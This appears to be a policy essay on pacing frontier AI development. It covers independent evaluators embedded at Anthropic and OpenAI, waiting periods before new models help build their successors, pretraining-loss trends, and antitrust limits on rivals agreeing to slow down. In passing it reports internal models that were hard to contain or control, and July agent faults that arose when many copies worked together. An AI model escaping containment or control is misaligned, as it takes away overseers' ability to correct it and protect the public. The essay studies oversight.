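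In a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold for automated research. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. But a safety policy that depends on thresholds works only if somebody notices in time that a model has crossed one, and METR published its review in November, almost four months after 15 July.

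In early December, EconoTimes reported that Anthropic had postponed its next frontier pretraining run until at least January 2027. If METR's findings caused the delay, that would be a much bigger result than a corrected report. The timing suggests they might have, but Amodei had been calling for slower development since September, so Anthropic might have delayed the run anyway.

### The comparison with bank examiners

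Amodei cited banking as a precedent for embedded evaluators, since government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff. The day-to-day work is similar. On-site examiners can see how a bank makes decisions without having to rely on what it chooses to publish.

Karpf noted that banks admit supervisors only because the government makes them, and argued that such monitoring doesn't work without the threat of "draconian fines". Bank examiners certainly have much more power behind them than outside evaluators at AI companies. In the United States, examiners work for public agencies, and a bank can't dismiss them for findings it dislikes. If they discover unsafe practices, their agency can order the bank to stop, fine it, remove its executives or limit its growth. In 2018 the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017 until it had dealt with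 failures in its management, and the limit lasted seven years. An equivalent order to an AI company might forbid it to train a more capable model until its safety work had improved.

An embedded evaluator can't stop a training run, block a release, fine the company or compel it to hand over a document. Amodei wants a law requiring companies to admit evaluators. Such a law would prevent a company from throwing them out, but it would not give them those powers unless the legislature added them. The outside auditors that companies have promised to use under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, also lack these powers.

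The best answer to Karpf is that a public report can have effects even without legal force. NPR reported that METR's findings about Anthropic led to calls for new regulation, and the findings also led to the questions from Byrne's committee. Apollo and Transluce embarrassed OpenAI just by describing their terms. A company that sells to cautious businesses, competes for idealistic researchers and faces new legislation has reasons to avoid a damning report.

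But publicity is slow and depends on other people to respond. A warning about a training run may appear after the run has finished, especially if the company can review and redact it first. A report that one company has broken a promise to slow down also gives its rivals a reason to break theirs. That prospect might deter the company from cheating, as the game theory suggests, but if it didn't, the result would be the race that everyone had been trying to avoid. A fine or a halted training run, by contrast, would punish only the company responsible.

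Karpf thought a closer comparison was Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's misleading accounts before the energy company collapsed in 2001. It is a good example, but it doesn't quite support his argument about government force, because American law already required Enron to have an outside auditor. The problem was that Enron chose and paid Andersen, which had a lot to lose by offending its client. A legal duty to hire evaluators could fail in the same way if each AI company could pick its own.

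### Money, friendship and the power to end the arrangement

Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture does not fit that standard well. According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic will fund Accenture's evaluation work directly, and Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic acknowledged in its announcement that pooled or government funding would be better, and said it was paying because neither exists yet. That is honest, but it doesn't remove the conflict of interest. Accenture also advises clients on using Claude, so it may be reluctant to say publicly that Claude is dangerous.

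Transluce avoids part of the problem by taking no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing costs, equipment and workspace. METR raised about $71 million in funding commitments in the six months to August. Goodfire's independence is harder to judge. Mowshowitz thought its assignment looked much like contract work for OpenAI, but he also noted a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down.

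Salaries could weaken evaluators' independence even when their funding creates no conflict of interest. Karpf had seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. He predicted that evaluators who sat beside company staff, did similar work and earned a fifth as much would eventually apply to join them. People already move between evaluation groups and AI companies. Mikita Balesni, a founding member of Apollo, later worked on alignment evaluations at OpenAI. OpenAI's protocol includes conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods, which should help, but the field is so small that a strict ban would exclude many of the people who understand the models best.

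Personal ties cause a similar difficulty. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw under the legal standard of independence for accountants, who normally can't audit somebody they have lived with or dated. METR's reviews are some evidence against the worst version of this charge, because METR has publicly told Anthropic that its evidence was inadequate and that it may have missed its own warning threshold. But METR agreed both times that the risk was low, and outsiders can't tell whether a more distant evaluator would have judged the same evidence differently.

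Gyges's stronger objection is that Anthropic can take back any authority METR has over it. Amodei promised continuing access, but that promise wouldn't stop a future chief executive from ending it. OpenAI's pilots expire on their own. Transluce and OpenAI intend to begin a broader assessment in early 2027 but haven't settled the details, so OpenAI can see how critical the first report is before it agrees to the terms of the second. An evaluator that wanted to be invited back would therefore have a reason to be gentle, though this may not change what Transluce writes.

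A company can also weaken an evaluator without changing its contract. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that the company had dismissed them abruptly and left former colleagues afraid to work openly with outside safety organisations. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact during its investigation of the July incident. The three acknowledged that other versions of the events were circulating, and they have a grievance against the company. If they are right about the fear, though, it would particularly damage the pilots, because assessors who can't read the company's messages depend on employees to tell them where to look.

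## Waiting periods, and whether development has slowed

Evaluators can report that a company is moving too fast, but they can't slow it down. On 30 November 2026, in his second essay on pacing, Amodei announced two measures that might slow Anthropic down. The company would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build its successors. It had also delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that this delay, from November to January, would last at least six weeks.

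### The loop

When an AI company finishes a model, it uses the model in its own research. The model writes code and runs experiments, so the company builds the next model sooner, and that model is even better at research. The best public evidence that this loop is already running is METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, Anthropic said in November that it had met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research.

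Suppose a generation of models takes eight weeks to develop, and each new model cuts the time to the next by a fifth. The second generation takes 6.4 weeks, the third 5.1 and the tenth about one. If this pattern continued forever, an unlimited number of generations would fit into 40 weeks (8 + 6.4 + 5.12 + … = 40). No real project could do that, because training runs take time and companies run short of chips. But a modest gain per generation could still leave people very little time to examine each model.

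A fixed wait would set a minimum time for each generation. If no useful work could go on during a 14-day wait, each generation would take at least 14 days, however good the models became, and there could be at most 26 a year. A 60-day wait would allow at most six, and a 90-day wait at most four. Amodei called the waiting period "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop", referring to the rods that slow the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

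### What the wait forbids

Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Parekh explains that the company's safety and security staff can use the model immediately. During the wait, the company can also continue capability research with older models and keep training the next one.

The waiting period doesn't apply to sales, but Anthropic has separately paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous requests.

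Permitted and forbidden research will sometimes be hard to tell apart. A project that helps researchers find out why a model makes mistakes could improve the model's safety, its abilities or both, and for now Anthropic decides how to classify it. Amodei recognises that AI's part in AI research is a matter of degree. In a passage that Lifland quotes, he contrasts routine uses that go back years, such as writing code to filter data, with a future model that builds its own successor without any human understanding the process. He wants a rule that draws a line somewhere between the two.

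Amodei proposed a longer wait of "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially" for that rule, one of five he would like Congress to pass. It would apply to frontier models with "significantly greater capabilities", and a government agency could lengthen it substantially. The Straits Times saw the gap between Anthropic's 14-day wait and Amodei's recommendation as a sign of the pressure on AI companies to keep up with rivals and satisfy investors. That is probably right, since a company that waits alone takes on all the disadvantages of waiting. Amodei said that Anthropic might lengthen its wait and that even a short one keeps a new model from immediately starting work on its successor. But he presents the company's measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, so Anthropic could also shorten the wait or drop it.

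Two weeks is a short time to look for the problems that worry people most. annawang (2026) proposes a similar rule in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* and notes that more capable models may have faults that are harder to find in short tests, such as those that appear only when many copies work together or when a task lasts a long time. OpenAI's agents in July showed the first kind of fault. annawang would therefore start with a ten-day wait and perhaps raise it to 90 days.

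#### When the clock starts

A promise to wait "after training" doesn't specify when training ends. If a company could count the wait from an early checkpoint, much of it would pass before training finished. If the wait covered only the finished model, staff could use the last checkpoint before it, which may be nearly as capable.

annawang's answer is to have the company send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of a checkpoint's exact weights (the numbers that a model learns in training). Nobody could use that checkpoint inside the company, except for safety testing, until a fixed number of days after the auditor received the hash. The rule would cover a whole family of models as soon as any checkpoint was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait, and the company would pay a penalty if it wrongly claimed that a model was exempt. In an emergency, the auditor could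 release one named checkpoint early, for instance to counter a harmful model that was already causing damage.

The fingerprint would give an auditor a dated record of exactly which model the company had tested, and the company could not later substitute another. But to find a checkpoint that the company never registered, the auditor would have to see how staff were using the company's computers, which takes something like the access METR's team has at Anthropic. Someone would also have to decide what "substantially more capable" means. If the definition were too loose, a company could get around the rule with a series of small improvements.

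### How much time a wait gains

If a generation takes eight weeks, a company develops about 6.5 a year. If all other work stops during the wait, a 14-day wait lengthens each generation to ten weeks and cuts the number to 5.2 a year. A 60-day wait cuts it to 3.1, and a 90-day wait to 2.5.

In practice, research would continue with the older model. Suppose the company gets 80% as much done per day with that model as with the new one. During a 14-day wait, it would do 11.2 days' worth of work and lose 2.8 days, so a generation would take about 59 days instead of 56. With a 60-day wait, a generation would take 68 days. With a 90-day wait, the next model would be ready before the current one's wait ended. The company would spend part of the time using a model two generations behind the newest, at 64% of full speed, and a generation would take about 73 days.

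| Wait | Generations a year if all work stops | If research continues at 80% speed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| 14 days | 5.2 | 6.2 |
| 60 days | 3.1 | 5.4 |
| 90 days | 2.5 | 5.0 |

For the wait that Anthropic adopted, parallel work therefore shrinks the cut from 20% to about 5%. The result depends heavily on how much better the new model is than the old one. If the old model worked at half the new one's speed, a 14-day wait would reduce the number of generations to 5.8, and a 60-day wait would reduce it to 4.2. A wait has more effect when each model is a much better researcher than the last, which is also when the loop is most dangerous. This is an advantage over a rule that burdens a company equally however quickly its models improve.

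More detailed models give similar results. Lifland estimated how long the waits would delay both AI that fully automates AI research and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's latest model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

| Wait | Full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
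|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months, for 60 to 90 days | 3.5 to 5 months, for 60 to 90 days | 126 days |

On these estimates, a wait would delay full automation of AI research by about as long as the wait itself. It would delay the other two milestones by more, because the lost time builds up over several generations. Even the longest of these delays is much shorter than the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped for in September. Gould and Bostock concluded that his proposals would not gain that much time, mainly because the best model already in use is only slightly behind the new one.

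Both sets of estimates come from the same family of models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. Lifland stresses that his figures are the middle of a wide range. He also assumes, generously, that the longer wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. He still welcomes Anthropic's 14-day wait, partly because the company will learn how to run a waiting period before it needs a longer one.

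#### The delayed training run

Lifland estimates that the pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by less than the wait would, even though the delay looks bigger. He calculated a postponement of only two or three days, but he thinks that figure is slightly too low. Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods while the run is on hold, and the run will benefit from what they have learned when it starts in January.

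Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is consistent with Lifland's view, because a six-week wait could erase a good part of Anthropic's lead over OpenAI while hardly changing the date at which somebody builds a dangerous system.

How Anthropic uses the delay may matter more for safety than the delay itself. According to Constantin, the company had already moved dozens of technical staff from its main capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including several of its most senior capability leads. It also found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, though it is hard to judge how much this helped without knowing how serious the problems were.

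Amodei said that no safety or security incident had caused the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if he and his colleagues were not satisfied by January. Outsiders can see when a new model appears, but they never saw the original schedule, so METR's team inside the company is in a much better position to confirm that Anthropic gave something up.

### Safety cases before training

OpenAI relies mainly on the safety case it writes before a major training run. In principle, this could delay a run for years if nobody could make a convincing argument that it was safe, whereas a waiting period ends on a fixed date whether or not anyone has shown that the model is safe.

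The effect depends on who has to be convinced. OpenAI writes its own cases, and the published terms don't give embedded evaluators the power to reject them, so the company still decides whether to start a run.

Outside review would help, but might not be enough. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) criticises a stricter system in which a company must halt development if outside auditors find its case for deploying a model unconvincing. Westover's deeper objection is that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgements, under heavy pressure to let work continue, and companies could carry on dangerously "with a stamp of approval".

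Westover also thinks that checks on deployment may come too late, and compares them to braking only at the edge of a cliff. Thieves might also steal a poorly secured company's research methods before it had built anything dangerous. OpenAI's cases come before training, which avoids part of this problem but weakens the evidence, since the company has to argue about the behaviour of a model that doesn't exist yet. It can test smaller models and earlier checkpoints, but that helps only if the larger model behaves similarly.

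Lifland, Westover's colleague, accepts that disputed judgements are unavoidable but still wants governments to be able to block training. He considers that better than trusting companies to weigh the risks of their own work. The two positions are compatible, because a regulator could refuse the worst cases while a simpler rule set the general pace.

One simpler rule is a limit on computing power. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies regularly disclose how they divide their computing power, that an independent auditor check the figures, and that companies then reduce the share for capability research. In their example, that share drops from 64% to 19%, and most of the difference goes to customers. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year, about three times Gould and Bostock's figure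 for a 60-day wait. They think a year would probably still not be enough, and would use it to negotiate something more durable.

Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, warns that such limits seem fairly easy to game. For instance, work for customers can also produce training data, and Larsen and Dean's sample disclosure has to show that overlap separately. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic would rather block the internal use of new models than reallocate computing power. elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, reply that a compute cap is about as good as a waiting period or slightly better, and that the best policy would combine the immediate effect of a cap with the longer-term effect of a waiting period. Leicht would also combine methods, applying resource limits, safety standards and limits on speed in sequence.

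### The record since September

By early December, no public measure showed that frontier AI was improving more slowly than before the leaders endorsed pacing, and some suggested it was improving faster. This doesn't prove that the leaders broke their word. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) cites outside estimates that the largest training runs take three to four months. Many of the models released in the autumn had therefore probably begun training before 12 September, and a decision that day to train more slowly might not affect releases until 2027.

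#### Releases and benchmark scores

The companies kept releasing models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was available for outside testing by mid-November. Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, its fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis's *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026).

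Counting releases is a crude way to measure the pace of development. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so two names can stand for one advance. A company can also release several small improvements quickly or combine them into one large release. Release dates may reflect a shortage of chips or a marketing plan as much as the speed of research.

The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids some of these problems by combining many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs it, reported in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, five points above the previous high, held by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with it a week later. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so five points is about four months' progress at the old rate. Epoch said the new record was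 above the earlier trend.

One high score doesn't establish a faster trend, but it is hard to reconcile with a slowdown in publicly available models. The index cannot measure models that companies keep to themselves. It also cannot show how high the score would have been without any attempt at pacing, which anyone checking Altman's promise would need to know.

#### Pretraining loss

A company can measure its progress before it releases anything by using loss, which reflects how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, which is easier to picture. If a model's perplexity is four, its predictions of the next word are on average as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely words.

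On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record. Pachocki (2026) acknowledged in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that this gave competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position, but thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent. He suggested that companies adopt common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross each one until they had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. This would give pacing a number at which a company should stop and wait, which it had lacked in September.

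METR analysed the figures two days later. The figures covered 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same hidden sample of OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the data, with a break in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and about 0.156 a year after it, roughly seven times as fast.

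This is striking evidence that OpenAI's pretraining sped up, but it doesn't show whether the company slowed down in the autumn. The break came seven months before the endorsements, and the second line continues through September without another break. To detect a change after that date, METR would need several models that OpenAI started training since then.

The cause is also uncertain. It could be a self-improvement loop, but gw offers a more ordinary explanation, that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If gw is right, much of the sudden fall in loss came from a backlog of human work taking effect at the same time, and the rate should slow when the backlog runs out. gw doesn't claim to have proved this but thinks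 it should be the default explanation until someone offers a better one.

Benchmark scores did not start improving faster to match. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation for why OpenAI's loss departed from its old trend while the Epoch index did not. METR suggests that models differ in how much they benefit from writing longer answers, including when they reason through a problem. Loss measures how well a model predicts text, whereas many benchmarks reward solving problems with thousands of words of reasoning. A model can therefore improve greatly on loss and only modestly on benchmarks, or the reverse.

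That makes loss risky as the only basis for a limit. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded to Pachocki by publishing the company's loss curve. He considers loss excellent for research but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. Loss doesn't reflect what models learn later from reinforcement learning, such as how to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could therefore stay within a loss limit and still make its models much better AI researchers. Companies would also have to test their models on the same text, because scores on OpenAI's private code can't be compared directly with scores on anything else.

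#### What the companies report about themselves

According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), Google DeepMind said in October that it had found no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI was writing most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. The company attributed the unusually strong result of one model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing power and organisational investment.

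This is useful evidence against assuming that AI-written code always speeds up progress. But a steady rate is not a slowdown, and outsiders can't recalculate an internal index. Kavukcuoglu's late-November remark crediting recursive self-improvement for recent gains is hard to reconcile with the October report, even in the looser sense he intended, though the situation may have changed within a few weeks. The company did not say in the report that it had deliberately slowed down, and Hassabis had not promised that it would.

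#### Models held back

On 24 November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed the strongest models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back.

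The report relies largely on insiders whose claims outsiders can't test. If it is accurate, public models are not a reliable guide to the pace of development, because releases could become rarer while research inside the companies accelerated. Holding a model back protects the public from people who would misuse it, but does nothing to slow the loop if the company's researchers use the model every day. Anthropic conceded that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

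The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has proposed that Amodei's waiting period should begin only when a company releases the model to the public, according to a summary in *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026). Patel argues that using a powerful model to build its successor is riskier than letting customers use it, so a company that doesn't dare release a model should not use it to build the next one.

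The two risks differ somewhat. A model might be too good at finding security flaws to sell to the public, yet safe for a few supervised researchers to use. Patel's rule could also tempt a company to release a dangerous model early to start the waiting period. But it would stop companies from racing ahead in private. Under his rule, Anthropic's pause on releases would also keep it from using its newest unreleased model for capability research during the pause and for the full waiting period afterward.

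## Competition law and agreements among rivals to slow down

Competition law (antitrust law in the US) generally forbids rivals to agree to produce less or to improve their products more slowly, and the coordination that the leaders say they need comes very close to such an agreement. Anthropic ran little legal risk of this kind when it adopted its 14-day wait, because it made the decision alone. If it agreed with OpenAI and Google that all three would wait 60 days, a court might treat them as a cartel.

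### How a US court would judge a slowdown

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing how much they harm competition against how much they help it. Courts treat a few kinds, such as price fixing, as illegal *per se*, whatever the defendants' reasons.

Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a joint pause might be illegal per se. The participating labs would promise one another not to develop or release products, which looks like a limit on output. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court wrote that such limits are "ordinarily condemned as a matter of law".

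The same case helps the companies only a little. It concerned a plan by American colleges to limit how many of their football games appeared on television. The Court applied the rule of reason because sports teams can't offer games without agreeing on some things, but it still found the plan illegal. AI companies would struggle to make the same argument, since each already sells models without an agreement with its rivals.

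Safety may not count as a defence even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lower the quality of engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It reasoned that Congress had already decided that competition serves the public, and that judges could not exempt an industry because its members thought competition too dangerous.

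The AI companies' main argument for coordination, that competition pushes them to build AI too fast, is uncomfortably similar to the engineers' argument. Felstead suggests that a court might be more lenient with the AI companies because a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had never bought anything from them. But the engineers could have said the same about bridge collapses, which also kill people who never hired an engineer. The AI companies might do better to argue that customers buy more AI when they can trust it, since that benefits the market itself. This argument supports a shared testing standard better than a shared delay.

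A company that loses a private antitrust case pays three times the damage it caused. State attorneys general can also sue when the federal authorities choose not to. Felstead expects company lawyers to be wary even of agreements that would probably survive in court, because defending them could take years.

There is some evidence that this fear stops companies from cooperating. Chris Meserole runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, he testified that because of antitrust concerns, its members had not discussed how to counter distillation, in which Chinese developers train their own models on the outputs of American ones. Meserole speaks for companies that would benefit from looser rules. But they also had a strong commercial reason to work together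 to stop the copying, and by his account they still did not discuss how to do it.

### When following a rival becomes an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act covers only agreements. In *Brooke Group* (1993), the Supreme Court said that firms do not break the law merely by watching one another and keeping their prices high. By the same reasoning, one AI company could presumably slow down legally after seeing another do so.

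But companies have to be careful about what they announce beforehand. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law alongside the Justice Department, acted against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper advertising inserts. Its chief executive had explained on a call with investors how the company would end a price war if its only rival cooperated. The FTC treated this as an invitation to collude. Anthropic's June statement that it expected to slow down if other developers verifiably did the same has a similar form, though its stated purpose is very different.

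The September endorsements have already led to a lawsuit. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the four companies in California on 18 September. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country. They argue that the companies agreed to progress more slowly than they would have under competition, and that this reduces the value of a subscription. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that they object only to the "shortcut" of slowing down collectively, not to a company slowing down by itself.

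The complaint also cites the July petition, which is weak evidence of a conspiracy. Its signatories were asking the government for help, and since the *Noerr* case of 1961 the Supreme Court has held that competitors may lobby the government together.

The September posts are better evidence. In *Interstate Circuit* (1939), the Court found a conspiracy among film distributors who had all received the same written proposal and then acted on it, even without proof that they had discussed it with one another. But those distributors carried out the proposal, whereas Musk and Hassabis promised nothing. The plaintiffs may be more interested in Altman's response when asked about a joint plan, which Oreskovic reports was that he would not "pre-announce private discussions."

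The subscribers also have to show that the slowdown harmed them. The companies' best defence may be that no public measure had shown a slowdown by early December.

### Which kinds of cooperation are riskiest

The risk rises as companies move from sharing knowledge to restricting what each of them builds. The ranking below follows from the cases and Felstead's analysis, though a court would look at the details of each agreement.

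| What rivals share or agree on | Risk under US law | What would increase it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety findings | Low | Including plans for products, prices or training runs |
| Testing standards | Low to moderate | Shutting out smaller rivals, or promising not to release models that fail |
| A trigger for slowing down | High | One company's failed test halting another company's work |
| A schedule for development | Highest | Fixed delays that apply whatever the tests find |

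Companies already share some safety findings. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, but only models that were already public. Felstead suggests in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026) that fear of regulators may explain why they did not test unreleased models. ProMarket warns that even an alliance to exchange sensitive information and best practices risks violating Section 1. That risk should be manageable if the companies exchange descriptions of faults but not their commercial plans.

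The legal risk of a common trigger for pausing depends largely on who makes promises to whom. *Coordinated Pausing* describes several versions. In the mildest, each company decides for itself, under public pressure, whether to pause, which raises little legal concern. In another, each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses. Felstead considers this more defensible than a direct agreement between the companies, but if one company failed a test, its competitors would still have to stop work. Pachocki's idea of common limits based on loss would raise the same problem if the companies agreed to it among themselves.

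A joint 60-day waiting period would put rival companies on a shared schedule. It would apply even to a model that had passed every test, so the companies would find it hard to argue that safety required the full 60 days.

Felstead points out that the features that make a pause credible, such as firm commitments, verification and consequences for cheating, also help prove that an illegal agreement exists. Companies can therefore reduce their legal risk by keeping a pact vague, but this gives each of them less reason to trust the others.

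### European law

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, including those that limit production, technical development or investment. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the cartel. The comparison with AI is imperfect, because the carmakers were holding back a cleaner product and AI companies would be holding back a more dangerous one. But the case established that an agreement about technical development can be a cartel even if it doesn't involve prices.

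European law offers a clearer defence than American law. An agreement is lawful if it promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves substantial competition in place. The companies would have to prove all four conditions. They could argue that safer AI is a form of progress, but they would find it hard to show that a particular delay was necessary, because experts disagree about how long alignment research will take.

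The European Commission can't grant the companies a waiver, because the European Union stopped exempting individual agreements in 2004. Since then it has created only one informal safe harbour for standards that competitors set together, and it is limited to sustainability, according to Constantin (2026) in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*. She noted on 12 September that nobody had asked the Commission for clearance. The companies could still ask for informal guidance, such as the "comfort letter" the Commission sent drug makers in 2020 about coordinating supplies of medicines for Covid patients. An American exemption would not protect the companies in Europe, so a global slowdown would need a legal solution there too.

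### Ways round the problem

The most direct route in the United States is for Congress to pass an exemption. On 23 July, Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks and two members of the House introduced the bipartisan Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act. It would protect companies that address any of six kinds of risk by sharing information or jointly delaying the development or release of AI. The risks include help with making weapons of mass destruction, a substantial loss of the ability to oversee or switch off AI, and AI that improves itself in a way that creates one of the other risks.

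To guard against abuse, the bill would require a company to prove that it acted in good faith and only to address a covered risk, and to notify the Justice Department before joining a coordinated delay. The department could still ask a court to stop conduct that was likely to make the risk worse. Members of the Law Reform Institute, which advised the bill's sponsors, conclude in a Just Security article that abuse would be highly unlikely.

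The word "exclusively" could also cause problems for honest companies. Ben Thompson argued in September that a slower pace would benefit the leading companies commercially, and a company might lose its protection over a single email welcoming that benefit. If courts read the word more loosely, the safeguard would be weaker. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had also secured a narrow exemption for AI companies during negotiations over the annual defence policy bill.

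The Justice Department can issue a business review letter without a new law. The companies describe what they propose to do, and the department says whether it currently intends to sue. These reviews often take months, though during the pandemic in 2020 the department and the FTC promised to answer urgent requests within a week. The letter's main weakness is that it doesn't bind anyone else, so the subscribers in California could still sue.

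General guidance has the same weakness. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, and in February 2026 they asked the public what new ones might contain (Arnold & Porter, *Antitrust Agency Insights*, 2026). The Mercatus Center, a research group that favours free markets, replied that collaboration on AI can help competition. Guidance could make lawyers less nervous about joint research, but it would reassure them less about a common schedule. When the two agencies reassured companies about sharing information on cyberattacks in 2014, enough doubt remained that Congress passed an exemption the following year.

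Informal approval from the White House would not shield AI companies from antitrust liability for agreeing to slow down. In *Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about and approved of their scheme to support prices. The Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity without authorisation from Congress.

Congress authorised one kind of government-supervised agreement among competitors in the Defense Production Act of 1950. The president can invite companies to make a voluntary agreement after finding a possible direct threat to national defence or preparedness. Officials supervise the meetings, and the attorney general must find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would work. Companies that follow the agreement have a defence against federal and state antitrust claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this procedure for medical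 supplies in 2020. But the act presents such agreements mainly as a way to prepare for emergencies and expand production, so an agreement to slow production would be an awkward use of it.

A law requiring every frontier developer to stop at a given threshold would make an agreement unnecessary. Felstead writes that complying with a legal duty is "plainly not a conspiracy among competitors". Such a law would also bind companies like Meta that reject a coordinated slowdown, whereas an exemption only helps companies that want to coordinate. Felstead considers the law the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term.

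The National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees that qualifying joint ventures are judged under the rule of reason and can limit damages to the actual loss, but it expressly excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead proposes amending the act to allow temporary, reviewable restrictions that respond to a specific danger.

### The dispute over an exemption

Amodei wanted the government to mediate discussions between the companies "or at least enable" them by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to Fortune. That is less than some reports suggest he asked for. Permission to talk would not necessarily cover the limits on the rate of progress that his plan also proposes, so the companies might need a second, much broader permission to carry out any agreement they reached.

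Altman's view is that OpenAI does not need to wait for an exemption. This is true of the company's own safety work, but relying on it to negotiate a common pace with rivals would be much riskier.

Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, also thinks companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver implies. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, he points to several existing options with different degrees of protection and oversight.

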